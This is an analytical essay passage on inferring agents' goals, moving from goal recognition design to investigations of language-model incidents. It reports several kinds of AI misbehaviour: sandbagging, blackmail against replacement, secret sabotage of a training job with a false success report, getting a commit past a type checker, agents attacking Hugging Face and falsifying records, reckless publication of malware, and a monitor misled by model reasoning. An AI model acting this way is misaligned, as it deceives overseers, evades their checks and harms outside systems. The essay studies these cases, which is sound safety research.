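Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, in most cases two objects in sequence. After training, they offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, and gave each object a score. They used the choice rule from Baker's mazes to turn these scores into probabilities, treating a high score like a low cost.

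Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for about 90% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never seen together. They continued to value features of the first object after learning to pursue the second, and reversing the order of training could change their preferences. The object that last earned an agent a reward is therefore only a candidate for its goal.

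### Making the paths divide earlier

In the corridor that led to both A and B, the observer had to wait until the agent reached the end to learn its goal. She could also have changed the building so that the routes to A and B separated sooner. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) describes how to find changes that make an agent reveal its goal as early as possible.

They measure the problem by *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear. In their basic version, agents always take a shortest route, every action has a predictable result, and the observer sees everything. Worst-case distinctiveness is then the length of the longest initial stretch that a shortest route to one goal shares with a shortest route to another.

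Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates. Picture a grid five squares wide and five deep:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | · | · | · | International |
| · | · | · | · | · |
| · | · | · | · | · |
| · | · | · | · | · |
| · | · | Start | · | · |

The shortest route to either gate takes six steps, four up and two sideways. A passenger can take all four upward steps before turning, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. Only one of the 15 shortest routes to each gate keeps the destination ambiguous for that long. If passengers chose among these routes at random, they would take an average of 1⅓ steps up before turning. The measure is most useful when an observer is worried about the passenger who picks the most ambiguous route.

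A barrier directly above the entrance forces everyone to turn left or right on the first step, which reduces the worst-case distinctiveness to 0. Five of the 15 shortest routes to each gate are still open, so nobody has to walk further. Keren and colleagues require that no change make anyone's route longer, and among the changes that reduce worst-case distinctiveness the most, they prefer the smallest.

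Checking every route would take too long in a large building, so Keren and colleagues instead plan for two imaginary passengers, one for each gate, who get a small discount for every step they take together. The discount keeps them together as long as possible, but it must be too small to justify an extra step. In this hall, a discount of less than one-sixth of a step is small enough, since even four shared steps save less than one full step. The point where the passengers separate gives the worst-case distinctiveness.

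The barrier works only if passengers don't waste steps. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) also considers passengers who may take up to two extra steps. Without the barrier, such a passenger could walk up four squares, step right and step back, and after six steps still be heading for either gate. With the single barrier in place, she could walk around it and reach the same square in six steps. It takes three barriers to reduce the worst-case distinctiveness to 0. Gaps in camera coverage cause a similar problem, because a passenger may have turned unseen.

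Better methods of inference can't stop plans for different goals from starting the same way. *WoRD* (2026), which infers an agent's destination from noisy measurements of its position, notes that the best plans for different goals may look the same for a long time. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends the approach of changing the situation to agents that don't plan perfectly, such as those whose concern for future rewards changes over time. In all these methods, the designer needs a list of possible goals, and the agent's goal may not be on it. For example, a passenger who turns left on her first step may be looking for a toilet, which the designer may not have listed.

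### When the intervention changes the agent

An intervention can give an agent new beliefs. If the observer offers the man at the pump a full day's pay to leave, he may wonder what is wrong with the water. He might then go home because he is worried, or stay to find out more. The observer could make the same offer to a worker at a pump nobody suspects, but the comparison would help only if both men interpreted the offer the same way. Adams and Dickinson's second group of rats was a similar control, since those rats also became ill.

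Changing the situation can also give the agent a new goal. Suppose the observer tells the man that someone else has already poisoned the household. A poisoner may leave because he no longer needs to pump. A man who pumps only for his pay may leave too, because he now wants to be far away when the police arrive. If both leave, the behavioural definition would count the deaths as intended in both cases. It would be better for the observer to guarantee the wages, since that gives neither man a new reason to fear the police.

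Finally, an agent may recognise that it is being tested. A shopkeeper who suspects that a tourist is an inspector will charge a fair price whatever his goal is. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software kept emissions low in the laboratory, but on the road the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests with the same signs would not have shown whether the engineers wanted to make a clean car or just one that passed. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on the road.

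## Finding out why a language model acted

An investigator can often rerun a language model from the same starting point with one thing changed, which nobody can do with the man at the pump. If she has kept the instructions, files and messages the model received, she can run it a hundred times, then change one sentence and run it a hundred times more.

Knowing why a language model acted helps an AI company decide how to prevent a repeat. Suppose a coding agent deletes a program that monitors its actions. If it thought the program was slowing the system down, a filter that blocks deletions until someone approves them should be enough. But if the agent wanted to escape monitoring, it will probably look for a way round the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive safeguards. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), the post that gives this example, uses the term *model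 forensics* for investigating why a model acted.

The post counts a bad action as *misalignment* if the model knew it was going against what the user wanted, and as a *mistake* if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. Identifying the model's goal isn't enough to tell these apart, because they differ in what the model knew. For example, a model that cuts a corner to save effort has the same goal whether or not it realises that the user would object.

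### From reading to testing

The paper *Model Incrimination* (2026) sets out a two-step method. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought for ideas about why it acted. They treat these ideas as hypotheses, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. They then edit the prompt or the environment and check whether the behaviour changes as each hypothesis predicts. The investigators practised on six environments where models do something worrying. Nobody knows for certain why the models acted as they did in any of these environments, so the investigators looked for agreement between independent experiments.

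How a model interprets its situation matters because its interpretation may not occur to anyone else. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing fake defamatory material about Anthropic, the company that makes it, and made up different results. This looked like deception to protect the company, but Anthropic's investigation found that the model had taken the material for a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker plants hoping a model will obey it. The model had been trained to ignore such text.

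The post gives benign explanations for ten cases of worrying behaviour. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed on a maths test after reading about the consequences of scoring too well, often because it took this information as an instruction to do so. Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve a prompt for solving maths problems, and often just wrote the answers to the practice problems into it. It stopped when it had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The investigators attributed the original behaviour to poor judgement, but a model that was knowingly cheating might also stop, because the instruction makes it obvious that somebody cares whether it cheats.

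The list doesn't show how often worrying behaviour is innocent, since the cases were chosen to show that it can be. Some of the explanations are also only partly reassuring. For example, Claude Mythos Preview took aggressive steps that users would not have approved of, apparently in an excessive effort to complete their tasks. That explanation rules out a secret plan against the user, but a user whose files were deleted might not consider it benign.

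### The blocked commit

One of the paper's cases is about laziness. A user asks Kimi K2 Thinking for a small improvement to a code library. Kimi has to set up a *type checker*, a program that looks for places where code handles the wrong kind of data, and make it run before every *commit*, the step that records a change in the project's history. Then Kimi has to commit a small marker file. But the library already has many type errors, so the checker blocks the commit. Kimi can either fix all the errors or go against its instructions and get the commit through another way. It used a workaround in 13% of runs.

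In its chain of thought, Kimi often said that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It also argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's. So Kimi may have wanted to avoid the effort, or it may have sincerely thought it wasn't supposed to fix the errors.

To test whether Kimi was avoiding effort, the investigators reduced the number of errors it had to fix. If it was avoiding effort, it should have used the workaround less often as the errors decreased, and the rate did fall smoothly. To test whether Kimi had misunderstood what the user wanted, they asked it about the task in the third person. If it had misunderstood, it should sometimes have answered that the errors ought to stay, but it never did.

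The falling rate is good evidence that the amount of work mattered. It is weaker evidence of laziness, because a model might also be more hesitant to make hundreds of changes to someone else's code than to make five. The third-person answers count against hesitancy as the explanation, though a model may judge its own conduct differently from another's, as Kimi did with the secret number. Researchers could separate the two explanations by leaving all the errors in place and giving Kimi a command that fixes them at once. A lazy model would use the command, while a model wary of changing so much code would not.

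The investigators then asked whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove of the workaround. If it did, it might try to hide what it had done, so they let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. Only a broad review would catch the workaround. Kimi did not choose the narrow review more often after using a workaround than after fixing the errors.

How much this counts in Kimi's favour depends on how often a model that knows it has cheated would choose the broad review. Suppose such a model would choose it 30% of the time, and any other model 60% of the time. Each choice of the broad review then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.3, or 2, in favour of innocence. But if a model that knows it has cheated does not try to hide it, it will also choose the broad review 60% of the time, and the ratio is 1.

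The post concludes that the laziness is real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, but acknowledges that this could easily be wrong. Kimi may have suspected a test, or may not have understood what the two kinds of review would reveal. It may also have knowingly ignored the user's wishes but been unwilling to hide this. The last possibility is the most awkward, because Kimi would then be misaligned by the post's definition, however open it was.

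### Taking reasons away

In a well-known set of staged experiments, models sometimes blackmailed someone after learning that this person was about to delete or replace them. Self-preservation is the obvious explanation, but the prompt in one version also told the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% of runs to 18%.

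So one sentence was responsible for about four-fifths of the blackmail. It may have given the model a concern it would not otherwise have had, or reminded it of one it already had. The blackmail in 18% of runs still needs explaining. Macar and colleagues provide more direct evidence against self-preservation as the motive. They found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it then blackmailed anyone.

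To find out why Kimi K2.5 warned investors, Singh and Kroiz removed several possible reasons, separately and together. The user had asked the model to make a funding email as compelling as possible. The company's files showed that its main client was a government agency in Myanmar, which used the company's product to track an ethnic minority. Kimi K2.5 added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When Singh and Kroiz replaced these details with something mundane, the model never added a warning.

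Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate of warnings to 35%. Removing either the legal concerns or the risk to investors changed the rate by only about 10 percentage points. It fell to about 3% only when the investigators removed several reasons at once. Ethics was therefore the largest influence they found, but the model often gave the warning without it.

Changing the recipient gave a more surprising result. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, but in 29% of emails to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. If its only goal had been to stop the surveillance, the regulator should have been among the recipients it told most often. Singh and Kroiz infer that it mattered whether the recipient had money at stake. The model may instead have treated a board, but not a reporter, as entitled to see a confidential legal review. That explains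 the results for investors less well, because they were outsiders too.

Replacing Myanmar with Sweden lowered the rate only after the investigators had removed several other reasons. Those reasons were enough without the country, so testing the country alone would have made it seem irrelevant. Similarly, either of the wedding guest's two reasons would have been enough to make him travel.

According to the post, an edit can mislead in two other ways. An investigator may remove a reason from one document but overlook it in another, or she may change more than she meant to. For example, deleting the legal warnings from a report could also make the matter look less serious.

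### Sabotage in a staged laboratory

Some acts are hard to explain as mistakes. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a training job at a fictional AI laboratory, which was meant to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. In the scenario, the agent had already objected, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted where it could post.

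In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the team would notice and restart it, so it should "intervene subtly". It replaced an input file so that the job would appear to run normally but remove nothing. It then reported that the job had run successfully, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked specific questions. An agent that had misunderstood the job would have had no reason to work out which actions the team would notice.

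Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once in 20 runs, and ten other models never interfered secretly in a combined 200 runs. Many of those models also changed or halted the job without permission, but they told the team.

This is good evidence that Gemini meant to defeat the experiment, but its reason is less clear. It may have cared about the model in training, or it may have been trying to stay consistent with the objections the scenario said it had already made. In another environment, Singh and Kroiz traced a deception by DeepSeek R1 to a wish to be consistent with earlier behaviour that the investigators had made up. They could test whether something similar happened here by deleting the earlier objections and keeping the training job the same.

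Gemini may also have been playing along with what it took to be a test. In 12 of the 20 runs, it wrote that the scenario might be an evaluation. It committed secret sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but with so few runs, the difference means very little. Lynch and colleagues also caution against ranking the models by these rates, because they had refined the scenario by trying it on a few of the models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

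They also describe a case where it is unclear what the model knew. A fictional founder who was closing his company asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to send investors a figure for their final payout. The company's files listed a $35,000 transfer to the founder and a lawyer's instruction not to send any figure yet. GPT-5.5 sent the figure and later removed the transfer from the accounts, without writing that it was helping to hide fraud. In another run, it recognised that the figure was misleading and refused. The second run shows that GPT-5.5 could recognise the problem, but it may still have missed it in the first.

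### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas early reports had said they wanted solutions to the test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records.

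The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, the *flag*, as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

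The best evidence against the early reports is that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any of their tasks, so they didn't need to steal it. But they had read a research paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail anyone who had got the flag the wrong way. This gave them a strong reason to learn what the scorer checked.

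They were mistaken, as OpenAI had not included that check. METR believes the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags. An observer who knew this and assumed the agents did too would have found the attack baffling or looked for a more sinister goal. The agents' behaviour makes sense only in light of their false belief, as with the woman who carried an umbrella because she overestimated the chance of rain.

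METR also had an AI system read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason they seemed to have.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
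| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts hardly separate the first two reasons, since most agents had both. METR's conclusion depends more on a second classification, in which the system picked each agent's main reason. It chose the scorer for about 60% of agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the tags carefully and says that the two reasons were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might have wanted the record of another attempt to see how the scorer had evaluated that attempt.

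The word "solution" is also somewhat ambiguous. The agents had the flags but no legitimate way to obtain them, so a record of someone doing the task properly would still have been useful. But many agents were confident that no proper solution existed, so they had little reason to search for one. METR is therefore probably right about what most of the agents were looking for, although the split between 60% and 30% is very rough.

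Both reasons concern means to a further goal, passing the test. Some agents seem to have had another goal too, because they ran experiments that could ruin their own chances to get information for the others. Many of them believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag too early, so they thought they had little to lose. Their experiments are therefore weaker evidence of concern for the group than if they had given up much. One agent reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero".

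Other agents shared discoveries that were of no use in their own tasks, and some wrote that they wanted to help their peers. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations, and they may also have treated messages from each other as instructions.

The agents attacked Hugging Face without believing they were allowed to. They often wrote that it was outside their task, and one said it was continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Ethical doubts rarely stopped them, though one agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

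Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. This fits the goal of passing the test, because when the agents wrote about altering their records, they wrote about deceiving the scorer. Falsifying records could also serve to hide from the people in charge, but METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to escape human notice.

An observer might also try to infer an agent's goal from when it stopped. One agent had organised much of the earlier work on cheating but was not a main coordinator of the attack. It hoped that Hugging Face's systems would lead to the programs used in the test, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, as we would expect if it wanted those programs. But its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have reached the end of its run. Many other agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something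 outside their control shut them down.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found no sign that it had lied about them, but couldn't rule this out. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

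The investigators also couldn't rerun the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. With access, they could have told the agents that the scorer would check only the flag. An agent that just wanted to pass would then have submitted the flag, so one that attacked Hugging Face anyway would have had some other goal.

### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic could run experiments of this sort on its own incidents. Anthropic (2026) assessed four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them.

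In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later decided that Claude's writing did not justify such a strong claim about its beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to *biased reasoning*, meaning interpreting evidence selectively in a way that justifies continuing, and *recklessness*, meaning continuing with a task even when this could cause harm.

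In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model the outputs that Mythos 5 had received, one at a time, and they judged 79% to be from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

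Part of this gap may be reasonable. The fresh copies saw each output without the earlier context, and a model told it has no internet access should need more evidence before it concludes otherwise. The copies were also asked directly whether the system was real, whereas the original could avoid raising the question. Still, the evidence kept accumulating, and Mythos 5 never checked systematically.

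Anthropic learned more by editing the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, then letting the model continue. When the edits added signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs. If it had acted only because it believed nothing was real, it should have held back more often when that belief weakened.

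Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet made a clear difference. Mythos 5 then never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Whether the systems were real therefore affected what it did, but it was willing to go ahead when it thought they might be. This is close to what English criminal law means by recklessness, which is unreasonably taking a risk one is aware of.

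The model's answers to questions were less consistent than its behaviour. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to 88% of answers, but later in the transcript this fell almost to zero. It also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note (27% instead of 13%). When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it usually withdrew the admission. Any one of these answers alone would have given a misleading picture of what the model believed.

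The other incidents had different explanations. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. When it later realised its mistake, it stopped at once. An observer with only this record would probably conclude that the model would not knowingly attack a real system. But when Anthropic reran it from points in the transcript, it carried on in most runs.

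Anthropic found that the models had stayed focused on the exercise they were given, with no sign of a further goal. None of the models tried to hide what they had done. But as in METR's inquiry, an AI system that read a model's reasoning could accept the model's account too readily. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the internet was simulated.

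The experiments have weaknesses too. They started partway through transcripts in which the models had often already misbehaved, and in longer reruns another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses. Language models also graded most of the results. Anthropic was judging its own product, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes that report as separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

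### What a word like "lazy" can explain

We ordinarily use words like "lazy" and "reckless" for people. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise researchers who are too quick to use such language about AI systems. They compare research on whether models scheme with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In their view, the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and had no strong theory to guide them.

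The best-known reversal in that research came from Herbert Terrace, who had set out to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. When he studied the video recordings, he found that Nim often repeated signs that his teachers had just made. Nim did make the signs, but calling them sentences had described them poorly. A transcript in which a model seems to plot against its developers can be just as striking, and part of the plot may likewise have come from the prompt. Gupta and colleagues similarly complained in 2026 that researchers label behaviour with a mental term and then treat the label as proof.

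Some explanations of why a model acted are circular. If "lazy" just means that Kimi takes shortcuts, then laziness doesn't explain why Kimi took one. And if a researcher first describes an act as "deception", she has assumed the intention she was supposed to investigate, much as Duff's witness sees the movement of a fist as an assault.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a reply that it credits largely to Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. It accepts that models may not have coherent, human-like motives. One part of a model might produce an act while another part represents disapproval of it, and a model might have a belief at one point in a text and lack it at the next. The post therefore adopts something like Dennett's intentional stance. It defines a motive as a simple, easily described factor that helps explain a model's behaviour in many different contexts.

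On this view, a mental term is justified by what it predicts. "Lazy" is reasonably justified, because it predicted that Kimi would use fewer workarounds if it had fewer errors to fix, and that prediction could have failed. It would be better justified if it also predicted what Kimi does in unrelated tasks, such as whether it skips the tedious half of a long document. The critics could accept this and still object that "lazy" suggests more than the evidence supports, such as a feeling of reluctance. An investigator can avoid this objection by saying exactly what she expects the model to do.

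"Biased reasoning" is harder to defend. It suggests that Mythos 5 was reasoning towards a conclusion that would let it finish the task, but Anthropic also found that the model tended to continue whatever it had been doing. A reminder to stay within the exercise made it stop in 90% of reruns when given immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier. The model might therefore have called the internet simulated merely because it had repeatedly done so before.

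An experimenter could separate these explanations by starting from a transcript in which the model has been cautious and treated the internet as real. The model should stay cautious if it is merely continuing a pattern, but start finding signs of a simulation if it is looking for an excuse to finish the task.
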